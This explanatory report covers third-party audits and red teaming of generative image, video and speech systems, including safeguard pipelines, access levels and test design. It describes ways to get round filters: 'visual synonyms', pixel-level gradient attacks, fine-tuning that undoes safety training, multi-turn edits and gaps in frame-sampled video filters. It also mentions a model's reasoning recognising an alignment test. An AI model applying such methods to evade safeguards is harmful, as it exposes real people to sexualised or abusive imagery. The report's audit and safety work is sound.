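# Third-party audits and diverse-team stress tests of generative AI

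## What audits and stress tests are, and which harms they are meant to catch

Third-party audits and stress tests are two ways of finding harmful behaviour in generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text, images, audio or video. In a third-party audit, a body independent of the developer examines an AI system or its developer against stated claims or standards. A stress test, usually called red teaming, is an organised attempt to make a system produce harmful output in order to find and fix its faults. Developers run stress tests with their own staff, and many also bring in outsiders who know a language, region or profession that the staff do not.

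Much of the early work concerned chatbots that handle only text. Multimodal models, which take in or produce more than one kind of content, are harder to test. The same words can be harmless beside one picture and abusive beside another, and each request passes through several checks before the user sees a result.

### From request to picture

The model is the trained network, and the system is the product built on it, including its filters, interface and rules of use. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) make much the same distinction in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*.

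OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the safeguards in one of the company's image generators in enough detail to follow a single request through them. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks for a picture of her in a swimsuit on a beach. A language model first checks the request against OpenAI's policies. If it finds a violation, the image model never receives the request. The wording of this request gives little sign of a problem, since many people ask for beach pictures.

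In a second check, a multimodal safety model examines the words and the photograph together and can stop the process if the pair looks like a malicious edit. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation*, software also compares digital fingerprints of uploaded files with those of known child abuse images, and a separate classifier looks for new ones. The image model generates a picture only after these checks. The safety model then examines the finished picture and can withhold it. If the picture passes, the user receives it with an invisible watermark and a record of its origin in the file. OpenAI also monitors later use and suspends accounts in some cases of continuing biological misuse.

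Video needs more checks of the same sort. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* describes safety models that examine frames of the finished video and transcripts of its sound. Such filters are classifiers, programs that sort content into categories. The classifier described in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) accepts text and images and returns an overall flag, plus a flag and a score for each category of harm. People still have to decide which categories matter and what score is too high, guided by the written rules of use.

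Different tests examine different parts of this chain. A tester who types requests into the app has black-box access, meaning they can only send inputs and see outputs. If the beach request fails, they may not be able to tell which check stopped it. White-box access lets a tester inspect the model's weights and internal activity, and run or modify the model, so they could try the image model with every filter removed. Contextual access covers documents, logs, training-data records, internal test results and staff. An auditor needs it to learn who set the threshold on a filter, or whether anyone looks at the monitoring alerts.

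OpenAI's own figures for Images 2.5 show how much test results depend on which part of the system is tested. The company wrote prompts intended to produce forbidden pictures and ran them through the whole system. With one of the product's two models, 77.0% of the prompts resulted in a harmless picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% resulted in a forbidden picture that the safeguards didn't block. The last figure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced output judged harmful. An automated rater judged the output in this test, but in other tests the rater is a person.

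Of the results for sexual prompts, 10.4% were harmless, 89.1% were blocked and 0.52% were harmful pictures that got through. For political prompts, the figures were 90.4%, 9.2% and 0.35%. Someone testing the finished product would find it about equally safe on both subjects. They could not tell that its safety on sexual content depended almost entirely on filters, or how much harm might result if those filters failed. The prompts were deliberately hard, so the rates are a poor guide to how often ordinary users see such pictures.

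### What each kind of examination can find

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) define an audit, following a software engineering standard, as an independent evaluation of whether products and processes conform to regulations, plans, specifications and the like. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to the most capable AI systems in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want auditors to use unpublished company information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards.

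An auditor could check the 1.09% figure without writing clever prompts, by asking how OpenAI chose its test prompts, having other raters label a sample of the pictures, and confirming that the tested version is the one on sale. The auditor could also interview the people who approved the launch. Brundage and colleagues favour this broad scope because risk comes from how software, hardware and management interact, and because a model can do harm inside a company that never releases it. They also propose four assurance levels, which grade how much confidence to place in an audit's findings given its access, time and methods. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

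A stress test can reveal failures that nobody had listed in advance. Ahmad and colleagues report that when outsiders tried the speech feature of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. Testers of the image generator DALL-E 2 got past its defences against explicit pictures by using "visual synonyms", words for innocent things that look like forbidden ones. Such a request is an implicitly adversarial prompt, which looks harmless but leads the system to produce something harmful.

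Fixed checks can miss large faults for years. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from face recognition, which is not generative AI but does handle images. The US standards institute NIST regularly tested commercial systems, but it did not measure differences between demographic groups until after an outside audit, *Gender Shades*. NIST then found that the systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

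Sources differ on whether audits and stress tests should be combined. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) repeats a warning from earlier security research that red teaming "is not an audit", and that treating it as one may lead people to share less about possible weaknesses. That is plausible, since staff have reason to be guarded with someone who is grading them. But *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for reporting audits, counts red teaming among the evaluations that an audit can contain. The two positions are compatible, because an auditor can use a stress test as evidence even though a stress test alone does not establish that a company meets a standard or that its claims are true.

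### First, second and third parties

Papers differ on what counts as a third-party audit. In the convention that Raji and colleagues describe in *Outsider Oversight*, a first-party audit is a company's examination of its own products. A second-party audit is done by a contractual counterparty, such as a customer, or by someone the counterparty hires. A third-party audit is done by an ostensibly independent body engaged for the purpose. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI, classifies contracted evaluators as second-party. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls hired auditors "external" and reserves "third-party" for auditors the company did not hire.

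| Who does the work | Raji and colleagues | *FLARE-AI* | *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | First party | First party | Internal |
| An independent firm that the developer hires to audit it | Third party | Second party | External |
| A journalist or non-profit with no contract | Outside oversight, but not conventionally an audit | Third party | Third party |

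So readers can't tell from the words "third-party audit" on a report's cover whether the developer paid for it. *FLARE-AI* lists several advantages of testing by outsiders: a larger pool of testers, wider coverage, freedom from conflicts of interest and a quicker response to new problems. But outsiders often see only the outputs, while a company's own auditors can examine training data and unfinished models before the product has hurt anyone.

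### The harms

Image tools can produce sexual pictures of real people who never agreed to them. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports that two US state attorneys general sued Elon Musk's companies in November 2026, alleging that the design of the chatbot Grok led to a proliferation of such pictures. Image tools can also produce child abuse imagery. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*, reports that plaintiffs allege Grok made naked images from photographs of them as children.

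Stereotyping and erasure are harder to spot, because each picture may be inoffensive on its own. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, cite a system that drew only Christian churches when asked for "a house of worship". Safeguards can also cause these harms. According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), OpenAI's researchers tried filtering sexual content out of DALL-E 2's training data, partly to protect women, and found that the model then produced fewer images of women overall. The filter would have passed a test that counted only explicit pictures. This is one reason to recruit in-group testers, people who belong to the group that the content is about.

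Deceptive media make false events look real. Rauh and colleagues describe a generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, which led several news outlets to report the explosion as real and caused a brief drop in the US stock market. Because the damage a fake does depends on more than the picture, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, separate three layers of evaluation: what the system can produce, how people respond to it in use, and how it affects society at large. A stress test of outputs mostly covers the first layer, so it can show that a model will generate such a picture but not whether a news editor would believe it.

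An image generator can give dangerous instructions by drawing a page of text. OpenAI tested Images 2.5 for this risk by having it write its reasoning and its answers to biology and cybersecurity questions inside an image, then grading the answers. Neither of the product's models reached the company's threshold for high capability in either field. OpenAI still applied its biological safety filter to every input and output as a precaution.

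The last kind of harm arises only when media are combined. Rauh and colleagues give the example of the caption "these smell bad", which is harmless under a photograph of a skunk but may be harassment under a photograph of a group of people. Separate text and image filters could pass both the caption and the photograph. Similarly, footage of a routine military exercise becomes misinformation once someone adds a voice describing an invasion. Testers were slow to examine such cases. Rauh and colleagues collected more than 200 safety evaluations published between 2018 and the end of 2023 and found that the vast majority assessed only text, with little or nothing for audio and video.

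### Where the methods came from

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace red teaming to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. American planners kept the colours during the Cold War, using red for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency had teams act as attackers against classified computer systems, and the practice then spread through computer security.

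AI auditing draws on older practices in accounting, safety engineering and medical device development. When companies began to automate their accounts in the 1950s, auditors kept working by hand, which *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, by Raji and colleagues, describes as working "around the computer". In the 1970s, a scandal at the Equity Funding Corporation and a new anti-corruption law pushed companies to build controls into their accounting systems, and auditors then had to examine the systems themselves. Safety engineering contributed failure modes and effects analysis, a methodical search of a design for foreseeable ways it could fail. Makers of medical devices must keep a file documenting each stage of development so that an inspector can later reconstruct what they did.

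Serious auditing and stress testing of generative AI began around 2022. That February, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to attack DALL-E 2 before its release. Later that year, the AI company Anthropic published *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), a study of text-only models, with a dataset of 38,961 attacks. In 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers tried to provoke chatbots at the hacker conference DEF CON (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, 2024). That October, a US executive order made red teaming part of federal AI policy, but the government has since rescinded the order.

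### When a test is a control

In risk management, a control is a measure that lowers the chance or size of a harm. An audit or stress test lowers neither until someone acts on its findings.

The red team for DALL-E 2 advised OpenAI to limit the first release to trusted users, and the company followed this advice, opening the system to about 400 people. Before deploying it, OpenAI also strengthened the defences that could be bypassed with visual synonyms. Later it changed how the product handled prompts such as "firefighter" that specify no race or gender. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that, in OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after this change.

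Majumdar and colleagues write that after a test, someone must track each finding, rank it by risk, fix it and check that the fix has not caused a new problem. Without that, they write, red teaming is "merely a performative exercise". Testing can even do harm if a company uses a good result to deflect criticism. Raji and colleagues, in *Outsider Oversight*, describe how the facial recognition company Clearview AI advertised perfect accuracy across all demographic groups, citing a test method from the American Civil Liberties Union, while it faced legal action in several jurisdictions over how it had obtained the images of faces.

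## Deciding what to test

An audit often begins with a question too broad to test, such as whether an image generator is safe. If testers have only that question, they will find some bad pictures, the developer will reply that every system makes a few, and neither side can prove the other wrong. To avoid this, the auditor writes down claims that specific results would refute before testing begins.

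### From a vague aim to a testable claim

A testable claim specifies the version of the system, the user, the harm, the modality (the kinds of content that go in and come out) and the failure rate that would count as too high. For the request to put a colleague in a swimsuit, the claim might be: "When an adult with an ordinary account uploads a photograph of a clothed woman to the app released on 1 December, with its default filters on, and asks for a beach scene, fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts produce a sexualised picture of her." If the claim left out the version or the user, the developer could dismiss a failure by saying it had since fixed the problem or that only an expert would have managed it.

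Other vague aims need different claims. The rates in these examples are invented.

| Vague aim | System version | User | Harm | Modality | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it spread lies? | Video app, 1 December release | Anyone with a free account | Realistic clip of a real politician saying something they never said | Text to video with sound | More than 1 in 200 attempts |
| Does it work for everyone? | Transcription service as a court has installed it | Court clerk | Errors that change the meaning of testimony | Speech to text | Error rate for one dialect more than 1 percentage point above the rest |
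| Does it erase minorities? | Image generator with all filters on | Teacher making slides | "A house of worship" always drawn as a church | Text to image | More than 90 churches in 100 pictures |

*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the court example. Speech recognition makes more mistakes with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and in a courtroom those mistakes can enter the official record. Testing the speech model alone would reveal the errors but not their effect on a trial. In the church example, no single picture is a failure, so the claim has to be about a batch of pictures.

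The failure rate is the hardest part of the claim to write. It depends on whether the attempts are ordinary requests or deliberately hard ones, like those behind OpenAI's 1.09%. The chosen rate also determines how much testing the claim needs. A system that fails once in 1,000 attempts has a 98% chance of passing 20 in a row, so 20 passes are almost no evidence that a system meets that limit. Bringing that chance down to 5% takes about 3,000 attempts. No failure rate is tolerable for child abuse imagery, so one confirmed failure refutes the claim, and testing can't prove it however many attempts pass.

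### What testers were doing in 2024, and since

Few published exercises were this specific when Feffer and colleagues reviewed the field in 2024. They studied six exercises, 104 research papers and the public comments sent to NIST. The exercises covered Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the chatbots at DEF CON. All were language models, but some of the papers dealt with images, including one on getting explicit pictures past the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator.

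The exercises had little in common. One focused on risks to national security, while others covered "harmful" behaviour of any kind. Developers hoped that a broad aim would produce a variety of attacks, but some testers who were short of time kept returning to the same harm because it was easy to provoke. Crowd workers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, whereas two of the developers reported testing for six or seven months before release. Specific examples of harmful output were published from only three of the six exercises. No exercise led a developer to withhold a model, and the full cost was not disclosed for any of them.

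The papers also differed in what they counted as harm. Feffer and colleagues separate "dissentive" risks, which people define and judge differently, such as hate speech or bloody images, from "consentive" risks, which are unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private information. They counted 69 papers on dissentive risks alone and 19 on consentive ones, and thought the balance was wrong. That criticism seems too strong for image systems, where stereotyping is a serious harm that people judge differently. But it shows why a claim about a disputed harm needs a written definition, because the developer can otherwise contest every failure.

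Feffer and colleagues warned that offering red teaming as a cure for every risk verged on "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them. They accepted that companies might do effective work in private, and noted that every exercise had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Their six cases came from news stories and public reports, so the evidence is stronger that outsiders could not judge these exercises than that the exercises failed.

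Their remedy was a bank of questions for testers to answer before, during and after an exercise. Beforehand, testers record which version they will test, what safeguards it has, what threat model they assume (who might cause harm, and how), why they chose this weakness over others, and how much risk is acceptable. During the exercise, they record the time, computing power, instructions, access and tools available. Afterwards, they state who will see the findings, who must fix the faults and how someone will check the fixes. The bank has no questions about language or modality, so an auditor of an image or speech system has to add questions about both.

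Practice has not converged since then. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined 38 exercises by people and 190 automated methods, and found 13 ways the instructions varied. Some did not define harm, while others included whole taxonomies of it. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Two exercises that test the same system for the same class of harm may have almost entirely different instructions. The collection includes work from as early as 2021, so it cannot show whether the newest exercises are more alike than the old ones. But *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) also describes a fragmented field, with little threat modelling and inconsistent measures. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teamers inside organisations, repeats the advice to define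 goals and match them to practical threats.

The 2026 study also measured how much the wording of instructions matters, using text alone. Feffer and colleagues rewrote five real sets of instructions to name a harm at three levels of precision, then had a language model follow them in 22,500 attacks on five other models. The vaguest and most precise versions both produced more successful attacks than those in between. Attacks tended to succeed more often when the instructions included examples of harm, and less often when they included explicit definitions. People may respond differently from the attacking model, but the results suggest giving testers a named harm with a few examples and keeping the full definition for whoever judges the outputs. Feffer and colleagues conclude that risk coverage is "a design decision rather than a discovery", because the instructions limit which harms an exercise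 can find.

### What NIST asks for

In July 2024, NIST published AI 600-1, the Generative AI Profile of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. The profile describes 12 risks and suggests voluntary actions to manage them.

NIST warns that current methods for testing generative AI before release may be inadequate, unsystematic or a poor match for real use. It asks companies to measure performance in conditions similar to real use, document where the results may not carry over, and share the results with whoever can approve a release. It also warns against extrapolating from anecdotal evidence, such as a model's score on a professional licensing exam.

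NIST recommends that regular assessments involve independent assessors "and/or" internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, so a company could follow this advice using only its own staff. It also says that anyone running a red-teaming or feedback exercise should have had no direct part in developing the same model. The teams should include a mix of professions, demographic groups and lived experience, and should know the culture in which people will use the system. They can be made up of experts, members of the public, both together, or people working with AI. NIST sets no minimum numbers or acceptable failure rates, so the auditor has to set them, which is the hardest part of writing a testable claim.

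The executive order that called for the profile is no longer in force, but in mid-2026 the web page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* still listed the profile, with a note that version 1.0 of the main framework was under revision. On 9 December NIST (2026) released a draft of the successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. "SI" stands for super intelligence, NIST's new term for AI. Auditors can still use the 2024 profile because version 2.0 is only a draft, but they should give the profile's date when they cite it.

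### The coverage grid

NIST's 12 risks are a tempting list of things to test, but not all of them suit prompting. No prompt will reveal the environmental cost of training a model, or whether its maker vetted its suppliers. Suppose an auditor instead picks 12 harms that prompts can provoke. The product has four input-output routes: text to image, photograph and text to edited image, text to video with sound, and speech to speech. It works in 10 languages, and the auditor wants to know how it treats 30 population groups. The number of combinations, or cells, is

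12 × 4 × 10 × 30 = 14,400.

Twenty attempts in each cell would make 288,000 in total. At two minutes each, they would take one person 9,600 hours, which is more than five years of work, and someone would still have to judge the outputs. The evidence in each cell would also be thin, because twenty attempts have a 95% chance of producing a failure only if the system fails at least about 14% of the time there.

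The auditor loses little by not varying the group for harms that don't depend on it. Instructions for making a bomb, for example, are equally dangerous whichever group the user mentions. If only five of the harms depend on the group, those five need 6,000 cells and the other seven need 280, which cuts the total to 125,600 attempts. That is still far too many for most teams, so the auditor has to leave cells out.

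One way to decide what to test is to rank harms by severity. NIST advises starting with the most significant risks and documenting those that the organisation will not or cannot measure. Ranking by severity works well for sexual pictures of real people, where a single failure can do great damage, but badly for stereotypes, which do harm through repetition.

Ranking tests by exposure puts the effort where most people use the product. The auditor needs usage figures from the developer or the company running the product, and Raman and colleagues want both to disclose more about whom they serve. But this ranking can leave out small groups, and attackers don't need to behave like ordinary users. Feffer and colleagues cite studies in which attackers got past language models' safeguards by writing in languages the models handled poorly.

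Auditors can base tests on past incidents, which are problems that have actually happened. After the lawsuits over Grok, no auditor of an image editor has an excuse for not testing whether it will undress people in photographs. But a new feature has no past incidents, and records of incidents are patchy. NIST noted in 2024 that no formal channels existed for reporting AI incidents, and that the people running public databases chose what to track ad hoc, some of them by the amount of press coverage. NIST held a workshop on the subject in May 2026, but its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists sharing incident information as future work.

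Random sampling can find failures in cells that nobody suspected. Suppose the auditor draws 300 of the original 14,400 cells, which takes 6,000 attempts. If 1% of all cells are bad, the sample has about a 5% chance of missing them all. If only 14 cells are bad, that chance rises to 74%. Both figures assume that testers recognise a bad cell when they try it, which 20 attempts do not guarantee. Sampling also gives a mild caricature the same weight as a sexual picture of a real person, so it is a poor way to look for rare, severe failures.

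A sensible plan therefore combines these methods. With 20,000 attempts, an auditor could spend 6,000 on the random sample and 8,000 on the two worst harms, at 100 attempts for each route and language. The auditor could allocate the remaining 6,000 based on exposure and past incidents. Fixed quotas also keep testers from concentrating on the harms that are easy to elicit, especially when testers follow structured instructions like those of the STAR method. The auditor should publish the list of untested cells. Feffer and colleagues similarly ask that reports identify the significant risk areas that testers knowingly left out.

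### Common faults in a plan, and their signs

Many test plans cover the model but not the product. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming concentrates on flaws in individual models and overlooks how models, users and their surroundings interact. Reports on model-only tests typically name the model but give no app version or filter settings, and the testers worked only through a programming interface. The reported failure rate may be higher than users would see, because the product's filters were missing, or too low, because nobody tested features the product adds, such as editing a picture over several turns.

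Testing in a single language can be hard to spot when the plan lists ten languages but the report gives only one average. If a system fails in 1% of attempts in nine languages and 30% in the tenth, its average failure rate is 3.9%, assuming testers made the same number of attempts in each. Prompts translated word for word are another warning sign, since slang and innuendo may not survive translation.

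The most serious fault is letting the developer choose which harms to test. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) connects this to the warning about security theatre, since companies can adjust a red-teaming exercise by choosing threat models that fit their own preferences about safety. Signs of this fault are a list of harms that matches the headings of the developer's usage policy, no record of proposed harms that the developer rejected, and good results in every category. Unless a statute fixes the scope of the audit, the auditor can guard against this by writing a list of harms before seeing the developer's, then publishing both lists with a reason for each harm left out.

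## Getting enough access to the system

The access an auditor needs depends on the claim they are checking. They can find out whether an app will undress a colleague in a photo by using the app. Finding out whether it would still refuse with its filters removed requires internal access to the system, and only records can show whether the training data contained abusive pictures. Developers usually decide how much access to allow, so an auditor should be able to explain what each kind is for.

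### What outputs can show

Black-box access is enough to prove that a failure exists and to estimate how often a given set of requests produces it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats such access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the results show how the system behaves in practice.

That holds only if the audited system is the one sold. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, warn that a developer could have one version audited and release another, because the version that does best in an audit may not be the one that sells best.

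Auditors also can't easily tell from outputs which check refused a request. A refusal within a second probably came before the system made any picture, but a developer can add a delay or show the same message whichever check stopped the request.

In OpenAI's test of Images 2.5, the safeguards blocked most of the sexual prompts, so the test leaves open how often the model would fail without them. The failure rate for these prompts could be as low as 0.52%, if every blocked prompt would have led to a harmless picture, or as high as 89.6%, if none would have. For political prompts, the range is 0.35% to about 9.6%. Sending more prompts to the finished app would not narrow either range.

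Video filters raise a similar problem. If a filter checks one frame per second, a half-second shot has an even chance of falling between two checked frames. A tester who gets such a shot past the filter can't tell whether the filter skipped the shot or checked a frame from it and let it through.

Outputs are even less reliable as evidence about training data. A model can produce a forbidden output by combining things it learned from separate, lawful pictures, so the output does not prove that the data contained anything like it. Filters may also be hiding what the model can do, so harmless outputs don't prove that the data was clean.

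### What the inside of the model can show

For image systems, the most useful part of white-box access is often the ability to remove safeguards. An auditor can run the same prompts through the whole system, then with the filters off, then on a version of the model without safety training. Suppose the failure rate is 0.5% in the first run and 60% in the second. The filters are then preventing nearly all the failures. If the rate stays near 0.5% in the second run and rises only in the third, the model itself has learned to avoid producing harmful images.

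This matters most when someone else might run the model, because whoever downloads or steals it can run it without the filters. They can also fine-tune it by training it further on a few examples of their own. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, cite studies in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. Those studies used language models, so an auditor of an image model would have to repeat the experiment.

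White-box access also allows stronger attacks. A gradient measures how small changes to an input would change the output. An auditor can use gradients to work out how to alter each pixel of an uploaded photograph so that a safety check is more likely to pass it, then make the changes and repeat the process. The altered photograph may look the same to a person. Casper and colleagues report that such methods dominate research on attacking vision systems but are harder to use on text, because a word cannot change by a tiny amount. An auditor with only black-box access is therefore likely to miss more in a product that accepts photographs than in one that accepts only words.

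### What records and staff can show

An auditor cannot tell from weights and gradients where the training pictures came from. That requires contextual access, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access. They cite two audits, by Birhane and colleagues and by Thiel, that found previously overlooked hateful, sexual and child-abuse-related content in widely used training datasets.

The auditor must also be able to search the data freely. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a tool that checks whether a dataset contains a particular item may help with a copyright complaint but is probably too limited for a broad search for harmful content. A developer can compare its training pictures with the digital fingerprints of known abuse images and show the auditor the results. This check finds only known images, so the auditor also needs to know where the rest of the data came from and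 how the developer filtered it.

Auditors can quickly learn things from a developer's records that they could not learn from thousands of prompts. For example, one line of documentation would show how many frames a video filter examines. Internal test results show which harms the developer has already studied, so outsiders can spend their time on the others.

### How far the case against black-box audits holds for images

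Casper and colleagues conclude that white-box and contextual access allow far more scrutiny than black-box access alone. Their paper surveys other people's research, much of it on language models and image classifiers. Some parts of the argument are stronger than others for everyday harms, such as sexualised edits or stereotypes.

They argue that a system has too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it by trying some of them, so black-box tests can show that failures exist but can't rule them out. This is a serious limit for rare, severe failures but matters much less for common ones. If a generator draws a church 95 times out of 100 when asked for a house of worship, an auditor can discover that without access to its weights.

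Black-box testers of image products, like those of other AI systems, cannot study a system's components separately, so they often cannot tell the developer which part to repair.

Casper and colleagues also warn that developers who know the tests can correct the outputs on those tests without fixing the underlying flaw. For example, a developer might vary the people shown for "firefighter" but not for "paramedic". An auditor can catch this without white-box access by changing the words in the prompt, so it is a weaker reason to demand that access.

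Whether gradient attacks are worth testing depends on who the auditor is worried about. Few people who misuse an image editor will calculate changes to pixels. A determined attacker might, and doesn't necessarily need the developer's permission. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on the language models GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from developing an attack on an openly available model and then trying it on the closed one. Auditors can also use this method.

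Auditors can do most of their work on everyday image harms with the finished product, a way to switch off its filters, and good records. They need full white-box access when the claim concerns expert attackers or a model that others will be able to download or fine-tune.

### Why developers hold back

RUSI, a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts, including staff of AI companies, about the risks of giving outsiders access to AI models. The resulting Google-supported paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), lists seven: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering with it, bypassing of its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that continues after it should have ended.

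Weights are the most valuable target. Bucknall and colleagues note that training the most advanced models costs tens of millions of dollars, and that rivals could also profit from details of a model's design and training. Access can also threaten users' privacy. If Meta trained a model on pictures from Facebook and Instagram, for example, showing an auditor the training data might mean showing them people's private photographs. The findings can be dangerous too, since an auditor might discover a phrase that reliably gets a model to undress people in photographs, which abusers would want.

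Attackers also target auditors. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reported that attackers stole one of its access keys in March 2026 and used a large amount of credit on public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information but treated both incidents as near misses.

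Casper and colleagues reply that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly hire researchers from one another. Some secrecy also protects the developer from criticism. Bucknall and colleagues say that a company may hide its training data to avoid liability for copyright infringement or mishandling data. An auditor should therefore ask for a specific reason for each refusal and not accept "trade secrets" as a reason to refuse the whole request.

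Auditors also need to keep some information private. If a developer records the test prompts, it can train on them or block them, and the next audit will give a falsely good result. Bucknall and colleagues define a privacy problem as a case where the evaluator needs information that the developer wants to keep private. The problem is mutual if the developer also needs information that the evaluator wants to keep private. In an image audit, the evaluator might need the training pictures and the model without its filters, while the developer might need the prompts that caused failures in order to fix the failures. Bucknall and colleagues find that existing arrangements rarely consider the evaluator's privacy.

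### Safer ways to give access

One remedy is a secure room at the developer's offices, where auditors can work with the model but take nothing away. Casper and colleagues compare this with nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. A secure room suits work that requires viewing sensitive images, but it is expensive and the developer can easily watch what the auditors try.

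Auditors can also send their tests to the developer's machines, so the weights never leave. In one version, the auditor writes and debugs the tests on a mock model and mock data, and the developer then runs them on the real ones. Some results can still leak the model. Casper and colleagues warn that certain products of weights and internal activity might let someone reconstruct it, but they consider sharing a small subset of the weights probably harmless. They suggest a procedure for settling disputes about particular requests. The auditor also has to trust that the developer ran the tests on the right model.

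Bucknall and colleagues explore cryptographic and hardware-based methods that can reduce the need for that trust. In the simplest method, the developer computes a digital fingerprint of the model file before the audit and gives it to the auditor. If anyone changes the file, the fingerprint no longer matches. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing the weights, although such proofs have usually taken far more computing power than producing the output. Secure hardware can keep the auditor's prompts hidden from the developer while the model processes them. None of these methods can show whether a picture is harmful or whether the developer has handed over all its internal test results.

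With staged access, an auditor starts with limited access and gets more as the work requires. Hurel and colleagues use three levels. The first lets the evaluator send requests, see outputs and read basic documents. The second adds some internal information, the ability to fine-tune the model, and fuller documentation. The third gives access to everything, including weights, training data and internal findings.

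These levels don't fit image audits well. An auditor who wants to search the training pictures needs the third level of access for data but may not need the weights. Hurel and colleagues partly solve this by also dividing access by type, such as training data, settings and model internals. But they put changes to safety controls in the same category as changes to the weights, although an image auditor may only need to be able to turn off a filter. Auditors are therefore safer asking for specific functions than for a level.

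### What developers offer and what researchers want

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published a report on third-party assessments in August 2025. As Hurel and colleagues summarise it, outsiders should complement a developer's internal work by confirming that its evaluations are sound, testing its claims with their own methods, and adding to its capacity. Outside researchers want many of the same things but put more weight on access. While lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues criticise this claim as unsubstantiated.

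OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) focuses on how evaluators set up their tests. OpenAI asks them to report the claim they tested, the exact system and its safeguards, how much effort they put in, and how they checked that the result was valid. The advice is for text models and agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, but most of it also applies to image audits. In one set of cybersecurity tests that OpenAI cites, increasing the model's budget tenfold improved its performance by up to 59%. An image-editing model might likewise refuse a request made all at once but carry it out over ten small edits, so testers should report how many turns they tried.

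OpenAI has also let METR and another evaluator, Apollo Research, read its models' reasoning where they need it to judge deception or awareness of being tested. Apollo used this access to check whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly on a test. The model answered correctly, but the answers alone would have been too reassuring, because in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it had recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition.

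For an image system, the equivalent is a record of each request that shows any rewriting of the prompt, the score from each filter, and the check that stopped the request. This record would show whether the model or a filter refused, without exposing any weights. The playbook does not offer anything like this for images, nor does it offer weights or training data.

### METR at Anthropic

METR had unusually deep access when it assessed Anthropic in late 2026. The assessment examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, not image harms, but auditors of image systems will face similar terms.

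According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR passage that also lists scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

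METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on the main published benchmark index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. The missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. But METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended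 on them. It also published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

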